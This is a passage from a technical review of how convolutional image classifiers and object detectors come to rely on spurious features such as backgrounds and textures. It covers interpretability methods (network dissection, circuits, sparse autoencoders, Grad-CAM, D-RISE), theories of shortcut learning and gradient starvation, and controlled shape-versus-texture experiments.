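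Girshick and colleagues applied a simpler method to the detector R-CNN. They ranked millions of image regions by how strongly each activated a given unit in the last convolutional layer, then examined the top-ranked regions. Some units responded to people or text, others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections. The researchers displayed results for six of the 256 units.

A network can learn features for objects without being given object labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained a network on 2.4 million photographs labelled only by scene, such as bedroom or street. For each unit, paid workers looked at the 60 image areas with the strongest responses and named what they had in common. In the last pooled convolutional layer, 115 of the 256 units detected no object. Among the rest, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps,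 each to a different type. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart, which fits the previous section's account of training.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the image each unit depends on by covering small patches and recording the change in activation. In the deepest convolutional layer, the receptive field was nominally 195 pixels wide, but the part that mattered averaged 72 pixels. Luo and colleagues' mathematical analysis predicts a similar concentration of influence near the centre of the receptive field.

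Researchers can also compare layers by moving them to a new task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet at random into two sets of 500 classes and trained a network on each. They copied the first one to seven layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other set. Accuracy barely dropped when they copied one or two layers, dropped a little with three, and dropped more with four to seven.

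Copying layers into a new network lowered accuracy even when the new network was trained on the same 500 classes, if the copying stopped at a middle layer. Training had adjusted neighbouring layers to each other, and the new upper layers could not recover the match. This was the main cause of the drop in accuracy at layers 3 to 5. At layers 6 and 7, the main cause was that the features had become specific to their classes. When one set of classes contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, the drop at the last copied layer was 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

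When all the layers continued to train, networks that started with copied layers were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained from scratch, even after 450,000 further steps. Pretraining therefore has a lasting effect on a network. Yosinski and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether spurious features from the first dataset last as long as useful ones.

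### Counting the units that match a concept

Judging what a feature detects by looking at pictures is subjective. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, calls this a major limitation, since the judges are typically the inventors of the method. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues instead measured how well each unit's activations match labelled concepts. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels of more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to parts and objects. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions and marked the image areas above it. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked areas and each concept's labelled pixels over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

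That IoU limit for counting a unit as a detector is low. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels across the dataset, wheels cover 20,000, and the two overlap on 2,000. The IoU is 2,000/28,000 = 0.07, so the unit counts as a wheel detector, although 80% of what it marks is not wheel. Bau and colleagues found that using other limits changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

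In the networks studied, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Paid workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels in one network's fifth layer but only 37% in its first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people for the same layers. The automatic method can only choose from its own list of concepts. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

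Bau and colleagues also tested whether a single unit is the right thing to examine. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, making each new unit a blend of all the old ones. Reversing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned units with concepts much more than chance would, but a network can be just as accurate without this alignment. If no unit in a detector matches "pedestrian", the detector may still represent pedestrians with a combination of units.

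A match also does not show that the network uses the unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this by setting units to zero in a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes. The four units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the network's accuracy in telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%.

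| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| all except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing those 20 units reduced accuracy across all 365 scene classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes gave similar results, so in this network a small group of units provides most of the evidence for each class. Snow and trees are part of a ski resort. In a detector with the same arrangement, a few units for snow could provide much of the evidence for "skier", even though snow is not part of a skier.

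However, selective units are not always useful. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that classification improved after these units were removed from the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. Those layers come after the convolutional layers that Bau and colleagues studied.

### A car detector traced through its weights

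In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. One unit in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, responds to cars. Three of its inputs from the previous layer respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, so a part's effect depends on where it appears. Windows raise the car unit's activation at the top of the grid and lower it at the bottom, and wheels do the reverse. Car bodies raise it, mostly at the bottom.

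A version with only two rows and invented weights makes the arithmetic visible:

| Input | Weight at top | Weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| windows | 2 | −1 |
| car body | 0.5 | 1 |
| wheels | −1 | 2 |

An upright car scores 2 for windows at the top, 1 for a body and 2 for wheels at the bottom, for a total of 5. An upside-down car scores −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero. A shop window above the wheels of a parked bicycle scores 2 + 2 = 4, almost as much as the upright car. The circuit is a sensible way to detect cars, but it responds to any similar arrangement of parts.

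A claim about a circuit can be tested, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah and colleagues ran a strict version of this test on units that respond to curves. They set all the weights by hand, and the resulting units closely imitated the originals. In their essay, they report no such test for the car unit.

In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. That is a reasonable assumption for ImageNet, where each image has one label, but less so for a street camera.

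Superposition produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such units make circuits hard to trace because if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

### Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to separate mixed features in vision networks with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations of one layer. It rewrites the activations *h* as a much longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs *h* from that list:

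$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b$$

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large values or many nonzero entries in *z*. Suppose a dog activates units 1 and 2, and a car activates units 1 and 3. Unit 1 alone does not distinguish a dog from a car, but the autoencoder can assign one entry of *z* to each pair of units.

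Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. The method split some polysemantic units into clearer features and revealed curve detectors that no single unit showed. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the work to later layers. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a more recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt, to classify aircraft. Several of the features the autoencoder found matched recognisable aircraft structures. Sharma then blurred image patches and suppressed selected features to see how the class scores changed. Some features still responded to unrelated things, and the method located them only roughly in the image.

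Other recent papers look for better ways to work out what a feature means. The usual way is to collect the images that activate it most, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that this works only for features confined to one part of the image. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests each proposed meaning by intervention. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) presents a method that feeds the network a blank white image, switches a feature on artificially, and has a language model describe the result. All these studies used classifiers or general image encoders, so they don't show how cleanly a detector's features would separate.

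The usual summary, that convolutional networks go from edges to parts to objects, is therefore right as a trend. It is most reliable for the first layer, which, according to Yosinski and colleagues, consistently develops filters for edges and patches of colour when trained on natural photographs, whatever the task. It describes the last layers much less accurately. Bau and colleagues found units for 51 kinds of object in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, but also units for 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Late layers also contain features for background and units with mixed meanings. Finding an object feature does not show how much the output depends on it, which is part of the dispute over texture and shape that the controlled experiments address.

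### Saliency maps and D-RISE

The methods so far describe a unit across many images. A saliency map describes a single decision, by marking the parts of one image that affected it. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, starts with the feature maps *A*<sup>k</sup> of a late convolutional layer. It gives each map a weight, the average gradient of the class score *y*<sup>c</sup> over the map's *N* positions, and adds up the weighted maps:

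$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

A feature map gets a high weight if stronger activation in it would raise the class score. The resulting heatmap is only as detailed as the layer's feature maps, so software enlarges it to cover the image.

Occlusion tests show which parts of an image affect a network's output, without computing gradients. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top class became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel, so the most active feature is not necessarily the one that decides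 the class.

A detector returns many boxes, so a saliency map has to explain one of them. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues designed D-RISE to make such maps in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). To explain the box around the bicycle in the street photograph, D-RISE makes thousands of copies of the photograph, each with a different random mask blacking out some areas, and runs the detector on every copy. In each result it finds the box most similar to the original. Similarity is the IoU of the two boxes, times the similarity of their class probabilities, times the objectness score if the detector has one. D-RISE then adds up the masks, each weighted by its similarity, so the map is brightest in the areas that were visible when the detector still found the bicycle's box.

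Four masks with invented results are enough to show the principle:

| Bicycle | Railing | Similarity of best box |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.8 |
| hidden | visible | 0.5 |
| visible | hidden | 0.3 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.0 |

The bicycle's pixels receive 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the railing's receive 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The map would be brighter on the railing, so this detection would depend more on the context than on the object. D-RISE uses only the detector's outputs, so it works on one-stage, two-stage and transformer designs. A researcher can study a missed detection by supplying the true box as the target. However, blacked-out images look unlike the training images, so a box may disappear because of the mask itself rather than because of what the mask hides.

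### Wrong features that inspection exposed

A well-known finding from saliency maps is that a classifier used a photographer's source tag to recognise horses in PASCAL VOC. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the finding in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). When they placed the tag on a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it "horse". Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test images came from the same collection and included the tags.

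The model that made this error was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of hand-designed local features, although Szandała and Maciejewski (2021) attribute the error to a convolutional network in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*. The case shows that a dataset can contain a spurious feature that ordinary testing misses, but it is not evidence that a convolutional network learned this one.

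The husky and wolf classifier in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) is also easy to misread, because Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made it bad on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network. To test whether people would notice the flaw, they showed 27 students ten predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12, nearly half, mentioned snow as a possible cause. After the students saw which image areas had driven each prediction, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

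Szandała and Maciejewski repeated the task with a convolutional network and 40 photographs of each animal. They included some wolves without snow to keep the network from relying on it, but saliency maps indicated that the network used another spurious feature, leafless branches, which were common behind the wolves and absent behind the huskies.

To search for reliance on the background on a larger scale, the researchers computed what share of each Grad-CAM map fell inside a box drawn by an object detector. In a nine-class network, the share was 85% for dogs but only 28% for snowboards, where the maps highlighted the sky. Accuracy on snowboards was 82%, close to several other classes, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In VGG-11, a standard pretrained network, the share for one species of garden spider was 11%, and the maps highlighted the web. The researchers then pasted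 a deer's head onto a picture of a web, and the network classified it as the spider. This is only one composite image, but it directly tests whether the network relies on the web. The method also flagged valleys and seashores, where the surroundings are what the network should recognize, so a person still had to check the list. It cannot detect reliance on a wrong feature of the object itself, such as a taxi's yellow paint.

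### How far to trust the explanations

A saliency map can look convincing even when it depends very little on the network it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This should greatly change any map that reflects what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients during the backward pass, barely did. They still outlined the object, much as an ordinary edge filter would.

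Grad-CAM can mislead even though it passed this test. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a sofa beside a lake. The classifier's prediction follows the lakeside setting, but the Grad-CAM map for that prediction highlights the sofa. They also measured the share of attribution that several methods placed on the background. When they replaced backgrounds with ones from another class, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 95.9% to 82.1%, yet this share stayed fairly stable. Even completely blacked-out backgrounds received a noticeable share. A map centred on the pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that a detector ignores the street.

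The selection of examples can also mislead. Zeiler and Fergus illustrated occlusion with three photographs, and most visualisations show only the images that activate a unit most. If a unit responds strongly to wheels and moderately to railings, these images will make it look as if it detects only wheels. To guard against this, Olah and colleagues also examine moderate activations and test units with synthetic images, which takes far more work per unit.

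For safety, the most important use of these methods would be to find spurious features that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted signals in the training images of classifiers and checked whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for signals such as a slight background blur, which has no obvious shape or location on an explanation map. Some methods also indicated a spurious signal in networks that did not use it.

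## Mathematical reasons why training can favour the wrong features

Inspection can miss a spurious feature that nobody suspects, so it is useful to predict when training is likely to favour such features. Researchers study this with models small enough to analyse on paper. Much of the problem appears even in a model with two cues and one yes-or-no question.

### Two cues for a vehicle

Suppose a network uses two cues to decide whether an image contains a vehicle, and half the images do. The shape cue *s* is +1 if something in the image has the outline of a vehicle and −1 otherwise, and it agrees with the label in 90% of images. The background cue *b* is +1 if the image shows a road and −1 otherwise, and it agrees with the label in 95% of images. Given the label, the two cues err independently.

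Bayes' rule gives the output that minimises the loss, which is the frequency of the label for each combination of cues. A vehicle shape multiplies the odds of a vehicle by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and a road multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If a cue is −1, it divides the odds by the same number. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the factors become a sum:

$$z = \ln(9)\,s + \ln(19)\,b = 2.20\,s + 2.94\,b$$

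In 2,000 training images, the four combinations of cues occur this often:

| Vehicle shape | Road | Images with a vehicle | Images without | Score for "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 855 | 5 | 0.994 |
| yes | no | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| no | yes | 95 | 45 | 0.68 |
| no | no | 5 | 855 | 0.006 |

A vehicle off the road scores 0.32 and an empty road scores 0.68. Whenever the cues disagree, the network follows the background, so it is right in 95% of the training images. Its average confidence in the answer it chooses is also 95%, so its scores are perfectly calibrated. Without the background cue, accuracy would drop to 90% and the average loss, which training minimises, would rise from 0.12 to 0.33, so training favours using the cue.

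If the network is then used in a place where roads are equally common in images with and without vehicles, its answer still follows the background, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Its confidence is 99.4% in the half of the new images where the cues agree and 68% in the half where they disagree. Its average confidence is therefore 84%, well above its accuracy. Its average loss is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 of a network that always outputs 0.5. A network that used only the shape would still be right in 90% of images.

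Accuracy falls this far only because the background has a larger weight than the shape. If the shape cue agreed with the label 96% of the time, its weight would be 3.18 and the answer would follow the shape. Accuracy in the new place would stay at 96%, while average confidence would fall to 78%. A real network combines many cues, so its drop in accuracy will usually lie between these extremes.

### Shortcuts

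Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which work on the training images but fail on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on images that differ systematically from these, while the intended rule works on all three. The background rule in the vehicle example is a shortcut.

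Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to tell them apart by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. They note that a convolutional network's design would prevent this shortcut. The architecture therefore affects which shortcuts a network can learn.

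In the vehicle example, unlike the stars and moons, the shape always indicated the correct class, so the location added no information. Much of the theory tries to explain why training should favour a spurious feature even in such cases.

### Simple and easily available features

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest rule that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. For colour, a single straight boundary separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape needs a more complicated boundary but is almost always right.

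Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each input has a simple coordinate that separates the classes with one threshold and a complex coordinate that needs two. Either coordinate predicts the label perfectly, and the many remaining coordinates are pure noise. After training, the weights on the simple coordinate are larger than those on the complex one by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of coordinates. The weights on the complex coordinate hardly move from their random starting values.

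Shah and colleagues then tested standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Shuffling the digits among the images made the networks' outputs unrelated to the label, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no digits to use, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

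Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another test, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each of several complex features was always right. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. Unlike in the vehicle example, where using the background gives the lowest possible loss, these networks missed a better solution that they were able to learn. Shah and colleagues also found that a network's confidence stayed high when several complex features contradicted the simple one.

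These results depend on data in which it is clear what counts as a feature. According to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), earlier experiments used partly artificial images because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper provides one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can pick it up. Changing the size, colour and fineness of detail of image backgrounds affected how readily models learned shortcuts. The paper's theory predicts that a network can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. Even if the shape cue in the vehicle example were right 99% of the time, a network might favour a road that fills half the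 image.

### How a strong feature slows the learning of others

The error in the gradient formula shrinks as the network's answers improve, which helps to explain this preference. Once one feature is enough to get the training examples right, little error remains to train the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect.

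In this example, two features always distinguish vehicles from other images. The strong feature has an activation of 2 for vehicles and −2 for other images, while the weak one has activations of 0.5 and −0.5. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 170 steps, the strong feature contributes about 4.0 to the logit for a vehicle and the weak one about 0.25. The network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.986, so the error is 0.014 and both weights have almost stopped growing. Without the strong feature, the weak one would have contributed 1.36 after the same number of steps.

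Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a general version for networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of the weights. They define the strength *s* of a feature from the singular values of a matrix that describes how the outputs on the training examples depend on the weights. The network's response to feature *j* at the end of training is *z*<sub>j</sub>\*. For two classes and two features that overlap in the training examples, with the first feature stronger, they show that

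$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening the dominant feature therefore weakens the trained network's response to the other one. Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a small ReLU network on points in a plane. When they moved the two classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, the network stopped using the points' vertical position. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. They add that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training.

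That proof treats the features as almost fixed during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that learns its features through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch training described earlier. In its data, the label depends on whether two inputs have opposite signs, so neither input alone predicts the label. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of examples.

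The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The true signal also grows, but from a much smaller starting point. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most examples, the remaining error is too small for the signal to become as strong as the shortcut. Even with enough data to learn the signal if the shortcut were absent, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples but 0% on those where the shortcut is misleading.

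This proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a larger λ, the network eventually learned the signal too, but it used separate units and kept the ones that responded to the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also give formulas for a single idealised unit. The shortcut's contribution to the logit settles at ln((1−λ)/λ), which is 2.94 when 5% of examples are exceptions, the same as the background's weight in the vehicle example. The signal then grows at the rate

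$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. In this simplified model, the signal therefore grows about a third as fast when exceptions are a fifth as common.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that spurious features have a similar early lead in very wide networks. The effect of the optimiser is less clear. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that a three-layer network trained with SGD relied heavily on a simple spurious feature, while one trained with Adam, another common optimiser, learned more of the intended feature. However, Shah and colleagues found simplicity bias with several optimisers, and Adam did not prevent starvation in Pezeshki and colleagues' example. Different datasets may explain the disagreement. None of these results shows which features YOLO26's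 mixed optimiser favours.

### Rare exceptions and large networks

Networks also use spurious features when the object's own features are simple and always predict the label correctly, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied such easy tasks in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their theorems, the classifier is linear and the object's features determine the label. The background takes only two values and, given the label, is independent of the object's features. They found two ways in which training can still make the classifier rely on the background.

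The first, a geometric skew, arises because gradient descent tends towards small weights. If it runs long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate, it approaches the smallest weights that classify every example by at least a set margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples in image datasets requires larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background to classify most examples and the object's features for the few exceptions, such as cows on sand.

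Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions from the object's features, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. The weight on the background then satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If *r* is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Changing the background from +1 to −1 then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to make a prediction with a margin of 1 wrong. If *r* is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so the same change lowers the margin by at most 0.22. The theorem assumes the growth of the weights, and Nagarajan and colleagues do not explain it.

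A statistical skew towards the background can arise even if the final solution would ignore it. All examples start with about the same error, so the average early update follows the majority. If the background indicates the correct class in 95% of examples, this update increases the background's weight in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Later updates can undo this, but only slowly, because the errors are small by then. The background's share of the output shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving the share reached at *t* = 1,000 would take until *t* = 1,000,000.

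To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to small photographs and balanced the dataset so that the colour didn't predict the class. They then copied the images in which the colour matched the class until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying images doesn't change the geometry of the data, yet a convolutional network trained on the larger dataset relied more on the line.

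The number of exceptions also matters for networks large enough to memorise their training images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training such networks favours solutions that require less memorisation. In the 2,000 vehicle images, a network can reach zero training error by using the background rule and memorising 100 exceptions, or by using the shape rule and memorising 200.

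Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two image collections. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the matching land or water background, as Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, describe. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, hair colour correlates with gender. The researchers gave rare combinations more weight in the loss, one of several group-robust training methods, and measured the error on the combination with the most mistakes:

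| Dataset | Best smaller model | Large models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |

The average error fell as the models grew, so overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the rare combinations. The CelebA models were convolutional networks, but the Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on fixed features.

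The theorem behind the memorisation argument applies to a linear model with many noise inputs, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. The theorem guarantees an error of at least two thirds on the worst group only if at most one training example in 2,001 is an exception. In simulations, making the model larger did not increase the worst group's error when the groups were equal in size or the spurious feature was noisy enough.

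### Context as legitimate evidence

The case against background features depends on the object's own features remaining reliable. A distant pedestrian whose box is 10 pixels wide and 30 high has little visible shape, and fog or motion blur can remove most of that. The surroundings may then be the best evidence that a pedestrian is there.

In the vehicle example, suppose fog settles over the original streets, so that the shape cue agrees with the label only 60% of the time while the background cue still agrees 95% of the time.

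| Network | Original streets | Original streets in fog | New place with an uninformative background |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape and background | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| shape only | 90% | 60% | 90% |

Neither network is better in every setting. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on new data from the same source as the training data.

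Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, measured the conflict between using and ignoring the background in image classifiers. They pasted objects from COCO onto coloured backgrounds for one dataset and onto scenes for another, then trained 170 networks on each. One test paired clear objects with unrelated backgrounds, and the other put corrupted objects on their usual backgrounds. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for the coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for the scenes. Training methods meant to make networks ignore the background improved performance on the first test and reduced it on the second.

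The test with corrupted objects favours context by design, since every object in it had its usual background. In a real street, the context would be less reliable. Ying and colleagues propose representing objects and backgrounds separately, with a large weight on the object and a small one on the background. The background would then affect the result mostly when the object is unclear.

Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where the detector will be used. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core features as those whose distribution within each class is the same in training and testing, and spurious features as those whose distribution changes. By that definition, the road is spurious in the new place. In the fog, however, the distribution of the shape changes, so the definition, read literally,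 would make the shape spurious and the road a core feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

A developer needs to know whether the relationship between road and vehicle will hold wherever the detector runs. It may hold for years for a fixed camera above a motorway, but it won't for a detector used in car parks, farmyards and accident scenes.

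### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

It is also debatable whether non-robust features are "wrong". These are patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes to the pixels can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that images contain such features and that they explain adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network changes its answer. Geirhos and colleagues likewise count fine patterns that are almost invisible to people among the features that networks can exploit.

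Such a pattern may come from the object itself and may predict the label just as well in new images. A network that uses it relies on something a person would not use, but has made no mistake about the data. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medical or safety-critical work people may want a system that does better than human judgement.

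Fragile features are still a practical problem, regardless of what people can see. Shah and colleagues compared a classifier that averages many features with one that uses only the simplest. An attacker has to alter many features to change the first classifier's answer, but can change the second's with a small change to one feature. In their images of digits and vehicles, 99.3% of a disturbance designed to fool the network fell on the digits. A feature can therefore be accurate on every ordinary test image and still be a poor basis for a safety decision.

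### From small models to a full detector

These theorems show that ordinary training can make a model rely on spurious features even when the code is correct and no image is mislabelled. How often this happens in detectors, and how large the effect is, remain outside their scope. Most of the proofs cover linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer or networks of nearly unlimited width. They also treat the object and the background as separate inputs, whereas a detector has to extract both from the same pixels.

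The proofs for small ReLU networks also assume that training starts from random weights, not pretrained ones. A pretrained backbone may already make a complex shape feature easy to use, which could weaken the advantage of a simple background. But pretraining could equally supply features for roads and grass. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in many other ways on realistic tasks.

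In the vehicle example, each image has one label, but a detector learns from thousands of candidate boxes per image. In a street photograph with two cars, many of these boxes contain only empty road and are labelled as background, so road is weaker evidence of a vehicle for a detector than for a classifier.

Suppose that 95% of vehicle boxes have road around them, and so do 30% of background boxes. The presence of a road then adds ln(0.95/0.30) = 1.15 to the logit for "vehicle", and its absence adds ln(0.05/0.70) = −2.64. With these invented figures, the background would do more to make the detector miss vehicles that are off the road than to cause false detections on empty roads. Researchers can check this in a real detector by placing the same vehicle on different backgrounds and comparing its scores.

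## Controlled experiments on what networks and detectors rely on

In a controlled experiment, researchers change only one thing in an image, such as the background, and compare the network's outputs before and after. If the outputs differ, the change caused the difference, which a saliency map cannot establish. The best-known experiments of this kind tested classifiers, not detectors.

### Shape against texture in classifiers

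Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on images with conflicting shape and texture. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 everyday categories, starting only from pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers converted the networks' outputs to the same 16 categories.

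An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither. Among the answers that matched one of the two, the split was:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on drawings of edges. But these pictures look unlike any training photograph, so unfamiliarity alone could explain the failure. The conflict images are the stronger test because they look more natural.

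Networks may prefer texture because ImageNet rarely requires them to use whole outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 whose units each depend on at most 9×9 pixels. It still ranked the correct class in its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. They then repainted every training image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Of the answers that matched either shape or texture, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape in 81%, up from 22% with the original images, so convolution itself does not force a network to prefer texture.

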